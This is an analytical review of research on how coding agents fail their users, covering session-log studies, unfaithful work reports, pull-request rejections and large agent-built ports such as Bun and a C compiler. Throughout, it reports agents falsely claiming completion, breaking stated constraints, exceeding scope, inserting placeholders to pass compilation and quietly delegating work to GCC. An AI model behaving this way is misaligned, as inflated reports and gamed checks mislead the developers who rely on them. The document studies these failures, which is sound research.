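The tool publishes a session only if the developer commits something from it, so sessions in which the user threw everything away are missing. An LLM judge gave the published sessions an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

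About 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. Users deleted 29.8%, and agents overwrote most of the rest. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the share that reached commits was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the two figures describe different groups of users and tools.

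Code survival is a poor measure of requirement errors because users delete working code when they change their minds, and a missing feature has no lines to delete. If an agent built only the library's catalogue, every line could survive. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, but Baumann and colleagues point out that these users may have checked the code less closely.

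Users' objections are more informative. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, although the experiments on unclear requests suggest that questions help. Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. The two most common failures were work unrelated to the request, which is an extreme form of functional misalignment, and users interrupting the agent before it had delivered anything useful.

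### Developer pushback in 20,574 sessions

A correction can mean that the agent failed or that the user has just thought of something new. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) tried to isolate the failures and sort them by type. They combined the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

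The extraction had three steps, all using GPT-5.4:

1. The model read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every breakdown that the developer had objected to, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 records.
2. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%.
3. It labelled each remaining episode with what went wrong, the cause, the damage and how the episode ended.

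More than a third of the records rejected in the second pass were for omissions where the agent might have done the missing work outside the log. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| It misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
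| It reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| It ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label. For example, 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate report also involved a broken constraint, typically because the agent said it had met a condition when it had not.

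These shares cover only the failures that developers mentioned. A developer can fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it, but will probably have to tell the agent to stop ignoring an instruction. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the shares therefore understate faulty code relative to broken constraints.

### Which of these are requirement errors?

Tang and colleagues call all these episodes "misalignment", a much broader term than functional misalignment that also covers malformed commands and wrong explanations of a build failure. They did not count functional misalignment separately.

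Broken constraints, the largest group, often concern the agent's behaviour rather than the finished program. Developers complained that agents kept asking for confirmation, ignored an existing to-do list, or marked tasks as done without approval. A program can meet all its requirements even when the agent behaves this way. Other constraints applied to the program itself. For example, one developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. The 38.33% therefore can't be read as the share of failures in which software broke a requirement.

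Misread intent is closer to functional misalignment. In one session, a developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, called this pagination, and then had to explain why there was no way to go to the next page. However, 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes stemmed from an underspecified request. In some of these, the agent made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong, which is not a requirement error.

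Among all the episodes, the causes were as follows:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| The log did not reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| The request was underspecified | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| It expanded the scope of the task | 9.47% |
| It lost context from earlier in the conversation | 4.30% |
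| Its default habits overrode an instruction | 2.44% |

The figure for lost context is similar to the one from E2EDevBench, where agents lost track of a requirement over a long run in 1.9% of failures. Both figures suggest that forgetting is a minor cause, but a log can't show whether an agent forgot an instruction or disregarded it. The largest category in the table, used when no more specific explanation applied, could also include forgotten instructions. The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. The model's labels matched those the experts agreed on in 72% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%.

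Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and 2.99% with the agent correcting itself. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. However, the result is partly due to their method. They included only episodes in which a developer objected, so they would have missed any omission that an agent noticed and repaired before the developer saw it.

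### Fewer episodes, but a larger share of inaccurate reports

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a larger share of the episodes over that period, while faulty code made up a smaller share.

The rate probably fell because agents improved, but perhaps not entirely for that reason. Command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per user turn, compared with 0.132 for editor sessions, and most of the command-line sessions came late in the period. A shift from editors to the command line would have lowered the overall rate even if agents had stayed the same.

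The same shift weakens the finding about inaccurate reports, since these made up a larger share of episodes on the command line. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The rise for broken constraints was significant in both. Because the total fell, a larger share also doesn't mean agents made inaccurate reports more often.

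### Reports that claim more than the agent did

An inaccurate report makes a missing function harder to notice. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, the program failed because the database had no column called `extra_ips`. This was an integration failure, since the code did not match the database schema.

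Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined such reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, published in November. They took 1,221 of the inaccurate reports that Tang and colleagues had labelled, returned to the original conversations in SWE-chat, and kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. Because an agent may apologise for something it got right, two of the researchers also compared each claim with the record of commands, edits and results. This left 339 claims with enough evidence to classify.

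| Problem with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| – claimed completeness when a required part was missing or wrong | 110 | 32.4% |
| – claimed behaviour that failed under some promised condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| – treated an intermediate result as proof that a function worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported an action, number or check | 45 | 13.3% |
| Gave a wrong or unsupported technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
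| Credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 28 | 8.3% |

Some claims have two labels, so the rows add up to slightly more than the totals.

In one case of overstated completeness, a false report accompanied real work. The user wanted a web application page to offer domains in a dropdown list.

1. The agent changed a component called `IpMappingForm` and the server code behind it.
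2. It built the application, and the build succeeded.
3. It reported, "All changes are in place".
4. The page also had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes.

The edits were real and the build succeeded, but a build cannot detect this omission because a text box is valid code. The claim of "all" was false because the agent had left some controls unchanged. A test of the whole workflow would have caught this if it had used the unchanged controls. In the lending service, the equivalent would be an agent that adds the three-week due date to loans made at the desk but not to loans made through the website, then reports that every loan now has a due date.

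Other cases involved faulty connections. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. But the web page requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, where start-up took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung when the user tried it with the real program.

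Yang and colleagues found that resolving a reporting problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. Some of this effort went into finishing work that the report had described as done.

### How common are false reports?

The 69.3% applies only to false claims that a user caught and the agent admitted. Users may catch a missing feature more easily than a wrong explanation of a bug, so the share could be lower among all false claims.

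To measure how often false reports occur, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where possible. Of the 435 reports that described work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not support. Among the individual claims they could settle, about 484 of 2,356 were unfaithful, or roughly one in five. (They do not state this number, but it follows from the published scores of a detector they tested on those claims.)

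*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, used automated judges to search real transcripts for agents that oversold their success. According to Baumann and colleagues, the lab found this in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, much lower than the figure from Yang and colleagues. The figures probably differ because Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported statement about the work, including a wrong number of files, whereas Transluce was looking for seriously misleading behaviour.

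Neither figure measures how often requirement errors occur, because an agent can report unfinished work honestly or finish the work and describe it wrongly. The random sample shows that users should not treat a report as evidence of completion, but it does not show how many of the 162 reports concealed a missing function.

Comparing reports with the record can catch many of these claims. The detector, built on GPT-6 Astra and guided by the categories in the table above, found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found 60% when asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Such a check can only test what the report mentions, so it would miss the library's overdue emails if the agent forgot to implement them and left them out of its report.

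### Completion claims in AgentSWE

Session logs seldom show whether the delivered software worked, but a benchmark can test this directly. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports in the AgentSWE benchmark with the builders' own records. The builders had to make a new AI agent in the creation tasks and improve an existing one in the optimization tasks.

| Final reports | Creation | Optimization |
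|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| – of which the builder's records contradicted | 6 | 3 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| – of which the builder's records contradicted | 0 | 0 |

About a quarter of the completion claims on the creation tasks were therefore false by the builder's own evidence. In four of the six false reports, the builder said that code worked or had passed a check, although it had never run the final version. In another, Qwen3.6 said that a web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had scored both example cases 5 out of 100 and reported that no citations matched.

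This standard is lenient, because a failure on the hidden cases did not count against a report. The builders averaged 11.2 out of 100 on those cases for the creation tasks, so many of the claims that passed the comparison must describe agents that did little of what the customer wanted. A builder can mistakenly conclude that it has finished because its two examples work. Checking the report against the record will not expose this error, but testing the product against the full requirements can.

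The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's statement that something is missing seems much more trustworthy than its statement that the work is complete. Agents in Multi-step SWE and the Fluent UI experiment also reported unfinished work as complete.

AgentSWE also had ten editing tasks, which called for new capabilities in existing products. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, some of the new capabilities were missing, never called, or only partly implemented. In one delivery, the existing product rejected all 53 calls from the new code for handing a conversation from one channel to another, yet the program passed the automatic validity checks. Thirteen of the 33 delivered products also reported outcomes at run time that contradicted their logs or stored data, which could mislead users.

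### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

In many projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the code or close it. A rejected pull request is often not a clear sign of failure.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, from a dataset released in 2025. Maintainers had merged 71.48% of them. The researchers sampled 600 of the rejected ones, of which 562 were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason:

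| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 228 | 40.6% |
| Another pull request already did the same thing | 142 | 25.3% |
| It failed automatic builds or tests | 99 | 17.6% |
| The maintainers did not want the feature | 24 | 4.3% |
| The implementation was incorrect | 19 | 3.4% |
| The implementation was incomplete | 15 | 2.7% |
| It contained only setup or scaffolding | 13 | 2.3% |
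| The agent ignored or misread the reviewer's instructions | 9 | 1.6% |
| Other reasons | 13 | 2.3% |

Unwanted features, incomplete implementations and bare scaffolding together account for 52 cases, or 9.3%. Even this may be too high. In one published example of an unwanted feature, the maintainer asked for smaller pull requests, and in another, newer work had replaced the change. Neither maintainer complained about the feature itself. The title of one scaffolding example includes a warning not to merge it, so its author presumably never meant it as finished work.

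The 9.3% could also be too low. A pull request that nobody reviewed may have lacked many of its functions, and missing or unconnected code must have caused some of the 99 failed builds and tests. Ehsani and colleagues recorded only one reason per pull request and had no category for unconnected components.

The share of faulty or unfinished work is higher among bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined a random sample of 326 rejected fixes and found that 50 (15.3%) were incorrect or incomplete. Another 59 failed tests, and 72 were unnecessary because a different pull request had solved the problem. The paper did not separate incorrect from incomplete fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) has a separate category for fixes that solve part of the problem but leave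 key functionality incomplete.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests with at least one human comment to estimate how many rejections were the agent's fault. Only 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's statement that the change did not work. Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 117 had no visible reason. Counting every rejection as a failed delivery would therefore greatly exaggerate agents' errors.

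Pull requests are also unlikely to contain the errors that occur when a model builds a whole program. Most change a project that already has a structure and often tests, and the person using the agent may discard a bad result before submitting it.

A merge doesn't prove that the change was complete. Peralta and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 288 of 364 merged pull requests (79.1%) without visibly asking for revisions or adding their own. In the rest, revisions commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions, and less often with core functionality. Most of the 288 may have needed no correction, but a reviewer who didn't compare the code with the original request might not have noticed that a function was missing.

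## Large programs that agents have completed

Agents have also produced large programs that people now use. In 2026 several companies had agents rewrite systems of hundreds of thousands of lines, although in benchmarks agents often fail to complete much smaller projects. Most of these successes were ports, in which agents translate a working program into another language. The main requirement of a port is to behave like the old program, and anyone unsure of the correct behavior can run the old program to check.

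### Bun: 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and their memory mistakes caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude agents, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translate the whole program into Rust in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

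The main specification was the old code, which had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then wrote a second document listing how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million separate checks.

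The work went through five stages:

1. Agents translated three files as a trial.
2. They translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with 64 agents working on different parts of the program at once.
4. They got each of Bun's commands to run.
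5. They repaired the code until every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

At the end of the second stage, none of the program worked. In the two days after the first automated test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code on 14 May without deleting or skipping any tests. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 and would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year.

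### What went missing during the port

The agents made some of the same errors seen in the benchmarks. When Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, Claude substituted placeholders for functions that had compiler errors. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both problems stopped within a few hours. Later tests would presumably have exposed many of the placeholders anyway.

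Bun stores long file names in blocks. An agent set the block size to 64, where the original had used up to 2,048, and wrote in a comment that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. No test caught the temporary value, which cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A search for empty functions would not have found this error, because the code around the number was complete and worked on smaller projects.

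Another error disconnected a working function. Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from the version that users receive, along with anything inside it. In the lending service, the same mistake would look like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(email_borrower(&loan));
```

Borrowers would get their emails while the developers tested a debug build, but not after the release. In Bun, the missing call should have added files to a record that the development server uses to update a page when its code changes, so those updates failed in some projects.

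Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The true number could be higher, because the Rust version was available only as a preview at the time of the count. It was already in wide use inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the unreleased Bun's version number in his own copy of Claude Code.

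Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences. He read much of the Rust code beside the original, but people did not check every line. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried a number of commands himself. When a fault kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

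### GitHub's Copilot runtime: one component at a time

GitHub used Copilot to rewrite the Copilot agent's runtime from TypeScript to Rust. The runtime manages the agent's sessions, tools and calls to language models, and the new version is more than 800,000 lines long. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

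Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the port of GitHub's Copilot runtime to Rust, which took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The old runtime served as the specification, as Bun's Zig code had, but GitHub replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way. An interface between the two languages let old and new components run together. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests and reports that the team relied on automated tests and human review.

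This arrangement tests the connections continuously. If a new component uses a different data format from an old one, the fault appears while only one component has changed. In Bun, the agents translated everything before running any of it, and then had to fix thousands of errors at once. Sumner preferred this because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. Both approaches produced a working system, so neither was essential. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also replaced a runtime while it was in use, when it moved Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust.

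GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other products. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Across 128 pull requests, that would average over 6,000 lines each, which is a lot to review closely. The speed and cost of the port don't show how much of the old behaviour it preserved.

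### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A working program is a more complete specification than most documents, but its users may depend on behaviour that no test covers. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this hidden behaviour. Suppose the library's nightly job has always finished before eight, and staff print the overdue list when they open. A port that ran the job at noon could pass every test and still leave staff without an up-to-date list at opening time.

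Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the central code in about a week, but checking it was harder. The company could not rely on tests alone, because customers depend on quirks that the tests don't cover. It therefore checked the new service against the existing Python one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.

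Comparing outputs works especially well when they must be identical, because an agent has little room to misread such an exact requirement. Willison quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to port part of a JavaScript engine to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce the same output byte for byte, and the developer reports no regressions. He chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. However, this check also preserves the old program's mistakes. Bun's agents copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the error became reachable only because of the wrong block size.

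### A C compiler with no source to translate

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Anthropic's C compiler in Rust. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions for a processor, and much of the Linux operating system is written in C. The agents had no internet access and no existing compiler's source code to translate. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the system, for three families of processor. The experiment cost just under $20,000.

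Carlini's specification was short. It required a compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with the established compiler GCC, and could compile Linux. But the agents had large collections of compiler tests, from which they could learn what a correct compiler does in thousands of cases. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback that agents received. He thinks agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

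The agents divided the work by claiming tasks in a shared folder. This went well while there were many separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single large task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to isolate the faults:

1. Compile most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
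2. Start the resulting system.
3. If it works, the selected files are not the problem.
4. If it fails, compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

The agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the team also needed a way to find these pairs.

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of its test collections, but it did not meet the whole specification. The code it produced for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32. Claude had the compiler hand this stage to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating. The compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass on x86 even though another compiler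 had done part of the work. The Fluent UI demonstration pages hid unused libraries in the same way.

Adding features also broke old ones, as in FeatureLoop. Late in the project this happened so often that Carlini added an automatic check to stop new changes from breaking existing code. He tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but did not fully succeed.

Chris Lattner, an outside reviewer who has led several major compiler projects, was generally impressed by the code, according to Willison. He also argues in his review that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates coding.

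### Projects with new designs

Another project reproduced an interface instead of translating code. One engineer directed agents to build vinext, an alternative to the web framework Next.js, in about a week for roughly $1,100. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface and had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 tests of whole workflows. The missing 6% would count as omissions if the requirement was a full replacement, though they wouldn't affect a website that uses none of those functions. The builder lists four preconditions, beginning with a well-specified interface, and says the method would work much less well if any one were missing. This is an informed opinion, since the builder did not repeat the project without one of them.

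OpenAI describes a repository that agents built with no earlier human-written code to start from. After five months it held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools. Three engineers directed the agents, and roughly 1,500 pull requests were merged, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The average change was therefore under 700 lines, and the engineers could correct the agents several times a day instead of handing over a complete specification and returning when the work was finished. The project shows that agents can build something large without an old program to imitate, but its line count doesn't measure how well the result met its requirements.

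Engineer's Codex argues that new products are harder than rewrites because there is often no way to verify the result. People may not know in advance how a screen should feel or whether a function is needed. They settle such questions by trying things, so some requirements don't exist until the work is under way.

### What the failing tasks lacked

The successful projects differ from a benchmark such as E2EDevBench in several ways at once:

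| | Bun | Copilot runtime | C compiler | E2EDevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Working program and porting guide | Working program | Short brief, with GCC as a reference | Written requirements |
| Tests available to the agents | About 60,000 | Automated tests | Large public collections | Only those they wrote |
| Length of the work | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | Two weeks | Up to 200 steps |
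| Cost of the model | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | Just under $20,000 | Far smaller |
| Human involvement | One engineer monitoring the agents | One engineer leading, colleagues reviewing | One researcher improving the tests | None during the work |

The Bun port used far more agent time than SaaSBench allowed. If 64 agents had worked on Bun without a break for 11 days, they would have worked almost 17,000 hours in total. SaaSBench, in which most systems never ran stably, allowed three hours per system. The Bun port also used a newer model than E2EDevBench did.

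A working original and a good set of tests are not enough by themselves. The agents in the Fluent UI experiment had both, and several still delivered libraries with unused or missing parts. One difference is that Bun's tests ran the product itself, so the agents could not put the missing code in a demonstration page. Another is that Sumner noticed when Claude began writing placeholders and changed the instructions, whereas an agent in a benchmark would have continued without correction.

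Carlini's account comes closest to a controlled comparison, because he gave the same project to successive Claude models. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This suggests that the model made a large difference. But Carlini was also improving his tests and methods, so some of the progress may be due to him.

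### What a published success can show

One completed port shows that agents can build a large working system, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many teams tried. If a hundred companies attempted such a port and five succeeded, readers might well hear only about the five.

The failure Sumner expected could easily have gone unreported. He set aside a week to test whether the model could do the job. If it had failed, he would probably have gone back to fixing bugs in the Zig version and had little reason to write a long article about the attempt. Most of the other accounts also come from companies that sell coding agents and gain from the publicity, which makes successes more likely to be published. That is no reason to disbelieve the accounts, and Sumner and Carlini are both frank about what went wrong.

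### FrontierCode 2.0 and the maintainer's decision

A benchmark records every attempt, so it can measure how often agents succeed. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written code changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

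Maintainers also consider whether a change has good tests, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to maintain. As with real pull requests, they may refuse a change that meets its requirements, so the refusals don't show that half of the changes contained requirement errors. A merge also doesn't prove that a change is complete.

The score also applies to whole changes, not to single requirements. Suppose that each change had five requirements, that failures were independent, and that maintainers rejected a change only for an unmet requirement. A merge rate of 49.1% would then mean that the model met about 87% of its requirements. If maintainers rejected changes only for style or maintainability, the model could have met every requirement and still received the same score. Like the studies of pull requests, the benchmark covers only changes to existing projects.

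Microsoft reports that the maintainers of .NET's runtime merged 535 of 878 pull requests from a coding agent over ten months, or 61%. The rest would include any still awaiting a decision. Maintainers can choose which tasks to give an agent and ask for corrections before they merge, so the 61% can include changes that would have failed in their first version.
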